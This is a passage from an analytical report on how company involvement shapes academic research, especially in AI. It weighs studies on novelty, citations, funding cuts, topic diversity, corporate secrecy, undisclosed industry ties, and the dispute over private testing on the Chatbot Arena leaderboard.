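| Academic | 0.1013 | 0.1373 |
| Industry | 0.0987 | 0.1146 |
| Joint | 0.1015 | 0.1427 |

The gap in novelty between academic and industry papers was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of authors, institutions and terms. Academics had an estimated 23% higher odds of writing a paper in the most novel 10%, but the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.1). Joint academic-industry papers were no more novel than industry papers. Industry papers had more unusual combinations when datasets were involved, which fits companies' access to data that universities lack.

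The difference in patents is clearer. Academic patents remained more novel than company patents after adjustment. Joint patents scored highest for novelty, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that collaboration helps make patents more novel. But only 71 of the 25,305 patents were joint, compared with 21,669 from companies. After adjustment, the joint patents' advantage was only marginally significant, and they were not significantly more likely to be in the most novel tenth. Universities and companies may also reserve joint applications for their more unusual inventions, in which case collaboration wouldn't have caused the difference.

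Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked these scores against experts' opinions of the same documents, so a large distance between two terms could mean a clever combination or a muddled paper. Even so, it is useful to know that the gap between academic and industry papers is much smaller when measured from text than from references. The gap may be larger outside language processing, which was the most conventional of Liang and colleagues' five subfields.

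The two kinds of research may also be converging. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found that academic and industry papers on language processing had come to mention more of the same methods, tools and datasets, especially after 2018, when large pre-trained models spread through the field. Yamauchi and Katsurai had a language model try to distinguish abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without a company author, and it was right 61% of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right about half the time. They had expected joint papers to reflect companies' practical needs more visibly. But those needs may not show in an abstract, since researchers seldom explain there whose problem prompted the work or whose data made it possible.

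### From citations to usefulness

We can't conclude from the citation figures that companies make academic research more useful, because at least three other explanations could account for them without the research working better in practice.

Fame may be one reason papers from companies are cited more. Liang and colleagues suggest that researchers may cite papers from large companies because they seem more reliable. Companies also hire people who are already well known, and Gnewuch and Ruas point out that these people bring their networks with them. The share of new AI doctoral graduates who went into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, according to Stanford figures cited by Zhao and colleagues. Some of the citations that companies now receive might have gone to the same people if they had worked at universities.

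Computing power can also raise a paper's citation count. A team with enough computing power to train a much larger model can set a record that others have to cite, even if its method is no better than a university's at the same model size. The re-tests of transformers and optimizers tried to hold computing power constant for this reason, but citation counts are not adjusted for it.

Companies also release software and trained models that other researchers build on, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's BERT, a language model that was the most common method in Zhao and colleagues' collection of papers. Citations of BERT partly reflect use, because many of the people citing it had run it. But these users are researchers, and a tool that helps thousands of them write papers may or may not help anyone else. The effect also comes from releasing the tool, so a company shouldn't expect the same from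 only co-authoring a paper.

Direct comparisons suggest that citations are a poor measure of usefulness. Microsoft engineers who rated software engineering papers did not prefer highly cited ones, and the Predict Breast tool has been used millions of times without a paper in a high-impact journal. Patents cite a larger share of Microsoft's papers than of leading universities' papers, but partly because companies cite their own work. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers cited the most novel papers less than other papers over five years, while later patents cited the most novel patents more than other patents. If novel work takes longer to get researchers' attention, counting citations after three or five years will undervalue it.

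*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, summarises a study of 143,000 AI researchers in which those who moved to industry produced less cited, less disruptive and less novel work the longer they stayed there. This is evidence against the idea that working at a company makes people's papers more influential, and it suggests that companies recruit people whose work was already doing well.

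A better test would check directly whether papers are used. Researchers could draw 500 papers with a company author and 500 without, matched by conference, year and subject, then search for products, patents and released software that rely on them. They could also ask the authors, as Arshi and colleagues did for medical models. This would take months, whereas a citation count takes an afternoon, which is probably why citation studies are so much more common.

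Most of the figures are also old for a fast-moving field. Liang and colleagues' data end in 2020, and Gnewuch and Ruas's end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Company-funded papers had already fallen from 11% of the total in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas think companies were starting to bypass conferences, and point out that Meta released its report on the LLaMA language model only as a preprint. If companies now keep their most important work out of conferences, their conference papers could be less influential than those from 2015, even if their research has improved.

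## Whether working with companies changes what academics produce

Suppose a seed company looks for partners among 100 university groups that study plant disease. Twenty strong groups publish ten papers a year each, and the other 80 publish four. The company signs up ten of the strong groups and then does nothing for them. Its partners publish ten papers a year, while the remaining 90 groups average (10 × 10 + 80 × 4) / 90 ≈ 4.7. The partnership appears to have doubled output, although it had no effect.

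Companies also choose problems, which can bias a comparison the other way. A firm may want help with a practical problem that leads to a product but few further papers. Its academic partners could then look unproductive even if the firm helped them. The citation gaps between company and university papers may reflect both kinds of selection.

AI companies seem to choose people by their publications. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes reviews even for rejected papers, so they could compare authors whose papers were accepted with those whose papers were rejected but who had similar ratings and careers. Among authors who weren't already at one of six big technology firms, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage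 points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. For students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 points. The match wasn't perfect, since the accepted papers still had slightly higher average ratings. Either way, the researchers these firms hire already have better publication records than those they don't hire.

### Two teams, one discovery

Scientists sometimes make the same discovery independently. In September 2003 the journal *Cell* published two papers, back to back, on a protein that helps HIV leave an infected cell. Academics at Harvard Medical School wrote one, and researchers at the University of Utah and Heidelberg University wrote the other with a company, Myriad Pharmaceuticals. Both teams then had roughly the same scientific and commercial opportunities, so the choice of problem can't explain differences in what they did next.

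Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, found such cases by looking for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite side by side. Their sample has 33 discoveries from 1996 to 2008, mostly in the life sciences. For each discovery, at least one academic team had worked with a company and at least one had not. Some discoveries involved three teams, so there are 72 papers in total.

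For each paper, they followed the corresponding author, who was always an academic and usually the head of the laboratory. They counted that person's later papers and US patents that cited the discovery paper. Their statistical model compared only people who had made the same discovery, and adjusted for differences such as team size, experience and earlier publications. The coefficient for having a company partner was 0.313, which converts to a percentage as follows:

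e^0.313 − 1 ≈ 37%

Academics with a company partner wrote 37% more follow-on papers, or nearly eight more than they otherwise would have. Weighting the papers by citations raises the difference to about 50%. The same academics had over 99% fewer follow-on patents.

Bikard and colleagues attribute both results to a division of labour, in which the company handles the commercial side and the academics concentrate on the science. A scientist at a drug company told them that the company sent its specially bred mice to university laboratories, which ran experiments it couldn't do alone. An academic said that a partner's rapid-screening equipment had let the team work faster.

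The benefit depended on the discovery and the partner:

| Academics with a company partner, compared with others who made the same discovery | Difference in follow-on papers |
|---|---|
| All discoveries | +37% |
| Discoveries that more patents later cited | +54% |
| Discoveries that fewer patents later cited | −18% (not significant) |
| Partner over ten years old | +67% |
| Partner ten years old or younger | −3% (not significant) |

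A company grant alone had no clear effect in a larger sample of 540 simultaneous discoveries, where academics with a grant wrote about as many follow-on papers as those without one. The academics with company partners did not publish less on other subjects. Before the discovery, they had published about 15% fewer papers than their rivals, so companies hadn't simply picked the more prolific scientist of each pair.

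The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Scientists with a company partner wrote only about 8% more follow-on papers before any adjustment for differences between the scientists, 25% more after adjusting for earlier papers and location, and 37% more with the full set of adjustments. A sample of 33 discoveries is small for that many adjustments. Companies and academics also chose each other, perhaps because they expected to work well together, so assigning partners at random might bring no benefit.

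The patent result is weaker still. The 72 authors had only 32 follow-on patents between them, and a simpler test of whether an author had patented at all was not statistically significant. Even the least cited paper was in the top 1% of its field, so we can't learn much about ordinary papers from the comparison.

### How much collaboration is too much

Some collaboration with companies might help an academic, while too much might do harm. Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and Lawson (2015) investigated this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration*, using records of all the academics in the engineering departments of 40 major British universities between 1986 and 2007. They measured collaboration as the share of a researcher's grants from the main public funder of engineering that included an industry partner, so someone with industry partners on two of five grants would score 40%. The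 outcome they studied was published papers.

Researchers published more as companies took part in a larger share of their projects, up to an intermediate level, and then published less. The first partner may bring a new problem and money for equipment. A fifth probably brings weaker ideas, and the meetings and consulting take time away from writing. Companies may also steer researchers towards problems that journal editors find less interesting, or delay publication to protect a product.

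Selection could produce the same curve even if collaboration had no effect. Talented researchers who care a lot about publishing may choose to take on a moderate number of company projects, and they would have published a lot anyway. To account for this, Banal-Estañol and colleagues compared each researcher's output across different years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in talent. They also used instrumental variables, a technique that looks only at changes in collaboration that come from an outside source. It works only if that source doesn't affect publications in any other way. The curve remained with both methods.

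However, the measure covers only public grants with company partners, so an academic who did only confidential work for a single firm could score zero. It also counts every partner equally, although Banal-Estañol and colleagues had earlier found that joint projects produced more papers than purely academic ones only if the company partner was itself highly productive. A university that simply set a target for the share of grants with partners might therefore meet it but publish fewer papers.

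### When private money replaces public money

Governments sometimes cut research funding in the hope that companies will make up the difference. In 2004 the US government cut spending on university computer science by DARPA, its defence research agency, from $214 million to $123 million, citing growing corporate funding as one reason. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to researchers after cuts like this.

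The researchers linked grant records from 22 American universities for 2001–2017 to patents, biomedical papers and confidential tax records, which showed who had started a company. Their main sample had about 18,000 people. They looked for narrow fields, such as research on heart disease, where total federal funding had suddenly but temporarily dropped by at least 40%. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in everyone else. For example, if output falls from 10 papers to 8 in the fields with cuts and from 10 to 9.5 elsewhere, the estimated effect is a loss of 1.5 papers. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cuts.

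The effects differed sharply by outcome:

| Outcome | Change after a federal cut |
|---|---|
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Down by about 80% of the average |

The lost papers tended to be more basic and more heavily cited, while the extra patents were narrower and less cited than usual. Graduate students, postdocs and research scientists accounted for most of the drop in start-ups.

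Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, and private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any, so companies replaced only part of the lost money. Less money could explain why researchers published fewer papers, but it would not normally lead to more patents. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is who owns the results. Company contracts usually give the sponsor broad rights to them, whereas federal grants leave researchers free to publish their results or build a business on them. When a private firm owned a university researcher's patent, that firm had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

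Even so, the study can't fully separate the effect of having less money from the effect of having private money. An earlier version, *The Color of Money* (2020), concluded more directly that private funding had the opposite effects to federal funding, but it relied on the same kind of federal cuts, which change both the amount and the source of a researcher's funding.

Fewer start-ups may not mean that fewer people benefited from the research, even though start-ups are closer to practical use than papers are. A company that owned the patents could have developed the ideas itself, and many start-ups fail before they have a customer. The cuts in the study were also temporary and limited to particular fields. The Harvard Gazette (2025) raised similar concerns about start-ups after the government froze much of Harvard's research funding. But a cut across many fields at once could have quite different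 effects, because far more researchers would be competing for the same private money.

### AI researchers with two employers

Some AI researchers work for a university and a company at the same time, which provides another way to reduce selection. Joelle Pineau, for example, was both a professor at McGill University and a research leader at Facebook. In 2018 she published a paper with industry colleagues on problems with reinforcement learning research. Her papers with only university colleagues covered adapting cancer treatment in mice and controlling a smart wheelchair.

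In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) compared the papers that each of 3,965 such researchers wrote with mainly company colleagues to those they wrote in the same year with mainly university colleagues. This takes account of talent and fame, since the same person co-wrote both sets of papers. The study counted citations within five years, for papers published before 2018.

At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations and those without averaged 38, a gap of 202%. Among all papers by researchers with two employers, the gap was 71%. When Yue compared papers by the same person in the same year and adjusted for the university and the co-authors' records, the gap shrank to between about 13% and 45%, depending on the statistical model. This last range uses citations relative to the field's average, so the three figures aren't perfectly comparable. But most of the original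 gap came from other differences between the researchers and between their papers.

The remaining advantage was greatest for the most successful papers. A paper written entirely with a company affiliation was about 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5% than one written entirely at a university. The advantage was also larger at companies that published more AI research, which Yue takes as a sign that it came from those companies' data, computing power and engineers.

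One of Yue's examples shows how those resources can make an existing idea more useful. Researchers at Cornell University developed distillation, a way to train a small model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model needs less memory and computing power, so it is easier to run on a phone. Nearly ten years later, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google extended the method to neural networks and tested it on the company's speech and image data. The conference they submitted their paper to rejected it, but it had over 14,000 citations by May 2023.

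Selection can still affect comparisons of one person's papers. Pineau could have taken ideas that needed a lot of computing power to Facebook and kept the wheelchair work at McGill. A company might also block its weaker papers, which would raise the average for the rest. Yue describes a direct positive effect of companies on science in the abstract, but more accurately calls the main estimate a conditional correlation in the paper itself.

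### Researchers who leave for a company

Collaborating with companies and leaving academia to join them can have opposite effects on research output. Miserocchi and colleagues also compared computer scientists who moved to the six big firms with others who took tenure-track university posts. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing about 57% fewer papers a year relative to the university group. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other areas of computing. They estimate that these moves reduced the number of public papers by about 1,050 a year in AI and nearly 2,000 in other areas.

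This part of their study is less convincing than the ICLR comparison because the researchers who went to the firms had been increasing their output faster than the comparison group before they moved. If they were publishing more to attract a job offer, the estimated loss is too large.

Highly cited AI papers became more common among those who had joined the firms, but their research may not have improved. The measure covers only people whose papers from that year received at least one citation, and it could rise because a firm stopped publishing its weaker work.

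Some of the missing research may have become patents instead. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ufuk Akcigit and others in which patenting increased almost sixfold among researchers who moved to industry. In the study of simultaneous discoveries, academics who stayed at their universities and worked with a company patented less. The two results are compatible if the company's employees do the patenting.

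Moves between the sectors may also spread knowledge. Zhao and colleagues, who compared the language of academic and industry papers, describe a 2024 study by Jiang and others of 1,444 fellows of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. The study used difference-in-differences to analyze moves between universities and companies, drawing on 267,804 publications and 25,823 patents. According to Zhao and colleagues, these moves spread knowledge between sectors and countries, and academic research and industrial innovation are becoming harder to separate. But the ACM chooses fellows for major achievements, so the sample leaves out academics whose time in industry produced nothing. Knowledge can also spread without leading to a working system.

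### Which findings should apply to AI

The finding most likely to carry over is that an active partner can help an academic publish more influential work. The biologists benefited from mice and screening equipment they lacked, much as AI researchers benefit from data and computing power. In both fields, the gains were larger with partners that probably had more to offer, such as established drug companies and technology firms with big research groups. A small AI start-up that rents its computing power may have little to offer a university except a problem to work on, though that could still be useful.

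Among the simultaneous discoveries, company money made little difference without active collaboration. It may matter more in AI, because an AI group can rent computing power without a partnership, while a biologist can't necessarily buy a drug company's mice. A large gift could therefore provide some of the benefits of a partnership, though a gift that pays for one doctoral student probably couldn't.

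The drop in academics' patents may not carry over to AI at all. A new drug usually needs patent protection before a company will pay for trials, whereas software often reaches users without a patent. If AI partnerships divide the labour similarly, the division is more likely to show in who maintains the software and who deals with customers.

Too much collaboration should reduce publications in AI as well, because academics have limited time. But the turning point for British engineers is a poor guide to the one in AI, because AI papers take less time to publish than most engineering papers, and the companies in Yue's data were unusually willing to publish their research. If companies have since become more secretive, the decline would begin at a lower level of collaboration.

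The findings on federal cuts depend on contracts, so they should apply to an AI student whose sponsor owns the student's research results, but not to one whose fellowship has no such conditions. Even a student who doesn't own their results may be able to start an AI company, because skill can matter more than patents. The estimated loss of papers is harder to apply to AI, since the study counted only biomedical papers.

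None of these studies checked whether a method worked for its intended users. Researchers could adapt the simultaneous-discovery design to check this. They could find pairs of AI papers that introduced nearly the same method at about the same time, one with a company co-author and one without, and trace which team's version ended up in products. They would have to follow each team's code and later work, because a product built on the shared idea could draw on both versions.

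This design would still miss an important way companies can help, by influencing which ideas academics choose. As Yue points out, comparing teams that had the same idea removes that effect. If a seed firm persuaded the cassava group to switch from leaf photographs to getting clean cuttings to farmers, no second team would have made the same discovery, and the partnership wouldn't be in the sample.

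## What industry involvement costs in topics, openness and independence

A seed firm that can steer the cassava group towards more useful work could also persuade it not to test a home remedy that would hurt the firm's sales. Outsiders would probably never notice, because there would be no paper to read. Companies may also keep results, code and data to themselves, and researchers with company ties may reach conclusions that suit their sponsors. There is good evidence that secrecy and undisclosed ties exist, but much less on whether ties change researchers' conclusions.

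### Topics that companies and universities leave out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability.

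About 16% of company papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. Company safety research concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Universities paid more attention to ethics and bias.

To find out who studies AI in use, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to high-stakes settings and risks. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. This gave 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

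| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including false statements by models | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
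| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Total reported | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

The universities' 6% is hardly better than the companies' 4%, which Strauss and colleagues emphasise. Companies wrote relatively little about medicine and misinformation, but their share on accuracy was twice the universities', perhaps because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

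The search was crude. Its medical terms included hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it could have missed papers about patients or diagnosis. It also counted papers that mentioned a high-stakes setting without studying its risks, and only 26% of the medical papers were classed as safety research. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which are company reports on a new model's abilities and risks, so they may have missed some company work on persuasion.

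The companies' control of data may partly explain the universities' low figure. Only the companies have full records of what people ask their chatbots and how the chatbots answer. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters lonely users has to rely on small or old collections of conversations. If so, comparing the two groups understates the problem, because the companies' control limits research by both.

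An older concern is that companies narrow the range of AI research as a whole. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined AI preprints up to 2020. Software sorted the papers into more than 500 topics according to which words appeared together, and the researchers then measured how evenly the papers were spread. One of their measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares:

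H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For a field with four equally popular topics, H is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic has 70% of the papers and the other three have 10% each, H rises to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, which means the field is more concentrated. Another measure also accounts for how different the topics are, so work on medicine and law counts as more diverse than work on two kinds of image recognition.

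On most measures, topic diversity rose sharply after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Klinger and colleagues also found, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, that papers with company involvement covered a narrower range of topics than the others on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as recommendation, advertising and computer hardware, while academics did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics.

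The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them over three years, adjusting for the number of papers each had published. Companies' research was narrower than other organisations' in eight of nine versions of this comparison, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Another nine versions compared each organisation with itself over time. These can't isolate the effect of being a company, because none of the organisations became a company or stopped being one during the three years.

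Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT were among the organisations with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. These four universities also collaborated with companies most often. Company influence could explain their narrowness, but so could competition for the same conference places.

Klinger and colleagues defend variety in AI research partly as insurance. Researchers introduced many of the ideas behind deep learning between the 1950s and the 1980s, but hardware and data made them practical at scale only in the 2010s. If everyone had worked only on the leading method of 1985, those ideas might have been lost. Deep learning has since succeeded so well that concentrating on it may have been the right choice, and the study can't settle whether it was. Its data end before the chatbot boom, so they are a poor guide to how varied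 research is today.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar bias in research on social media. It grouped 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals into five subjects by the sources they cited. Authors with ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Platform owners might well prefer studies of users' mistakes to studies of how their platforms are designed.

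The pattern fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. Companies may have supported people who already planned to study misinformation. The typical words in the platform group also concerned the structure and dynamics of networks. Some of that research may be mathematical work that didn't need a company's money or data, rather than research on harm that companies refused to support.

### What companies publish and what they keep

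A company can be open about one part of its research and secretive about another. What outsiders can check depends on which parts it releases:

| What the company releases | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A paper | Judge the argument and try to rebuild the method |
| Code | Repeat the experiment, if they have the data and enough computing power |
| A trained model | Test it on new data and adapt it |
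| Training data | Look for leaked test answers |
| Records of use | Study what happens when people rely on the system |

Companies have released a lot of code and many trained models. Besides PyTorch and BERT, they have released the Llama and Gemma language models, which outsiders can download and run. By 2025, more than two million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Few university groups could have paid to train a leading language model, so many academic papers could not have been written without these releases.

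Arenko's staff looked for code in academic forecasting papers and found that universities are not always open either. Klinger and colleagues found that company researchers' papers more often contain words such as "code" and "GitHub", a website for sharing programs, and suggest that these researchers are more likely to share code. But the same group of words includes "bugs", so it may reflect research about software rather than the release of code.

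Companies release their work partly out of self-interest. Klinger and colleagues list several reasons from earlier research, including that publishing attracts talented staff and that new AI techniques make a company's own data and computing power more valuable. A company has good reason to become more secretive if those benefits shrink or if competitors gain too much from what it publishes.

Google DeepMind seems to have made its research harder to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that the company had introduced stricter checks on publication. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher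 could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Sherwood News recounts that staff also described the company holding back work that made Google's models look weak. Withholding poor results makes the published record misleading, whereas the delay mainly protects a commercial lead.

Publication counts give the report some support. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of public generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But the number also fell elsewhere, and Google DeepMind still published more than any of the six universities over the whole period.

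OpenAI has faced a similar accusation about its economic research. In December 2025, four unnamed people told *WIRED* that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this contributed to at least two researchers leaving the team. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts without seeing the unpublished work.

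Contracts can also limit what researchers say outside their papers. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Washington Post* story, describes a non-disparagement agreement that most staff at Google DeepMind in London signed when they joined. Some said it stopped them from warning the public about AI's harms. It is unclear whether the company could enforce the agreement, but staff may keep quiet rather than test it.

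Most AI start-ups publish very little. John Ioannidis, who studies how science works, and colleagues searched for papers from all 317 privately owned AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. According to 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on the study, more than half of the companies had never produced a paper or preprint with an employee as first or corresponding author. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more.

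Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, objected that many start-ups announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, which the study did not count. Ghosh thinks it matters more whether a company releases enough code, data or model files for others to check its results. This is a fair objection to measuring openness by paper counts, though results announced in a blog post without code or data are still hard to check.

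Many of these firms also have a commercial reason to keep their research secret. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it through a patent. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody pays Google to use it, according to Mohamed Abdalla, who studies AI ethics at the University of Alberta.

Most of these restrictions apply to companies' own employees, so they don't automatically apply to academics who work with companies. They affect academics when a company employee is a co-author, because the company may then have to approve the paper, or when the data come with conditions. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically give researchers very limited access and require the company's approval before publication.

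### Proof of ties and proof of bias

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' influence on academics with the tobacco industry's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite it as evidence that companies such as Google have tried to select and cultivate friendly academics. Evidence of such attempts is a good reason to look for ties between companies and researchers, but it doesn't show that the attempts succeeded. Company funding alone also doesn't determine whether a researcher is biased.

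Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for industry ties in 295 social media papers. They counted a tie if any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them, or written a paper with one of their employees within the three to five years that the journal's rules covered. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% mentioned any link to these companies. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

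The 49% does not mean that companies had influenced half of the research. Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but one such author is enough to count a whole paper. If 21% of researchers have ties and teams of three form at random, the share of teams with at least one tie is

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%

A tie could also be quite remote, such as having once written a paper with a Microsoft engineer, even if the social media study had nothing to do with Microsoft.

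However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues must have missed many ties. They read the CVs of academics who had edited the papers for the journals, and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. About a third of the editors had a tie. They estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or likely reviewer with a tie. That estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

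Other scientists can't easily check these figures because the team withheld its data to protect the people in it. The researchers disclosed their links to industry, including work on a $50,000 grant from Meta.

The study compared the papers' subjects, not their findings, so it doesn't show that the papers reached conclusions too favourable to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to research on drugs, passive smoking and food, where work with company links tended to favour the company. AI companies may have a similar effect, though its strength could differ. An AI experiment with public code and data is easier for other people to rerun than a drug trial.

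Company money could bias a whole field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a chatbot harms its users, and each publishes one paper a year. Half use long interviews, which find harm 60% of the time, and half use short questionnaires, which find it 20% of the time. Overall, 40% of the papers report harm. The chatbot's maker then funds only the questionnaire group, whose members start publishing three papers a year:

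(50 × 0.6 + 150 × 0.2) / 200 = 30%

The share of papers that report harm has fallen by a quarter, although no researcher has changed methods or reported results dishonestly. Checking individual papers for misconduct would find nothing. Detecting this kind of bias would require comparing the methods that companies fund with the methods they don't.

### Unequal access to a public ranking

Companies can also influence the tests on which researchers compare systems. Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project, became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that model A beats model B:

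P = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes (ignoring ties), and a lead of 11 points to about 51.6%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Companies also received very different amounts of data from the contests. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while the developers of 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

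Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each measured score is typically off by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena, the organisation behind the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the site keeps collecting new votes after a model's release, so the lucky part of the score fades. It calculates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks as more votes come in.

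LMArena is probably right that luck doesn't explain large, lasting leads. But private testing also lets a company learn which version the site's visitors like best, and new votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help companies find their best model. However, visitors may prefer long and friendly answers to correct ones. If they do, the chosen version might do worse at real work.

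Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much the data helps. When Arena data made up 70% of a model's training mixture, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on Arena-style questions can greatly improve a model's performance on them. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how far the model would rise in the public ranking.

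Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. LMArena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the ranking when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% excludes models that anyone can download but whose makers keep some parts private, which Singh and colleagues listed separately at 29.7% of the data. Together the two groups had 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena also says that any company may test privately, and that it helped Cohere, a Canadian AI company, with nine unreleased models in early 2025. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and the others were at universities or a non-profit institute. Singh and colleagues disclosed this conflict of interest. They say that Cohere had not tested privately before their investigation, and did so then partly to measure the advantage. Their experience as competitors led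 them to investigate, so in this case a company's involvement helped to expose a problem that academics without a model in the ranking could easily have missed.

The paper shows that access was unequal and gives good reasons to expect some distortion. How much that distortion changed any particular model's position is still disputed.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but it works badly, judging by the evidence from social media research. Fewer than half of the papers with industry ties disclosed them, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign of improvement over time. They suggest that independent authors write a specific statement, such as that they have had no funding from, employment at or collaboration with any social media company. Authors may think harder before signing that than before ticking a box. Journals could also check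 public records, but these miss most of the funding, so a thorough check would require companies to publish lists of the people they pay. Even full disclosure would only alert readers to possible bias, not correct a biased analysis.

Registering a plan before seeing the results gives more direct protection. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, for example, the researchers set the AI system's pass mark beforehand, so nobody could change it once the results came in. But a plan can't help if the company chooses a harmless question or refuses to supply the data.

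Singh and colleagues recommend something similar for public rankings. Every score from a private test would become permanently public, and each company could test perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena agreed to a weaker measure. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. This corrects for lucky scores, but companies can still keep their failures private. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argues that the hidden scores would have helped people judge how well companies are doing at building useful models.

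Contracts can give academics the right to publish. The seed firm, for example, might get 60 days to check the cassava paper for trade secrets but no power to block its publication. Agreeing on what counts as a secret is difficult, as recent talks between AI companies and outside safety evaluators show. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

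The companies worried that evaluators working inside one laboratory could take its methods to a rival. That fear is reasonable, but the information a company wants to protect may be what outsiders need to judge a model's risks. Reuters cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said such overlaps could lead to arguments and redactions. A promise of editorial independence therefore means little unless the contract specifies who decides what to remove. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, since the companies choose them.

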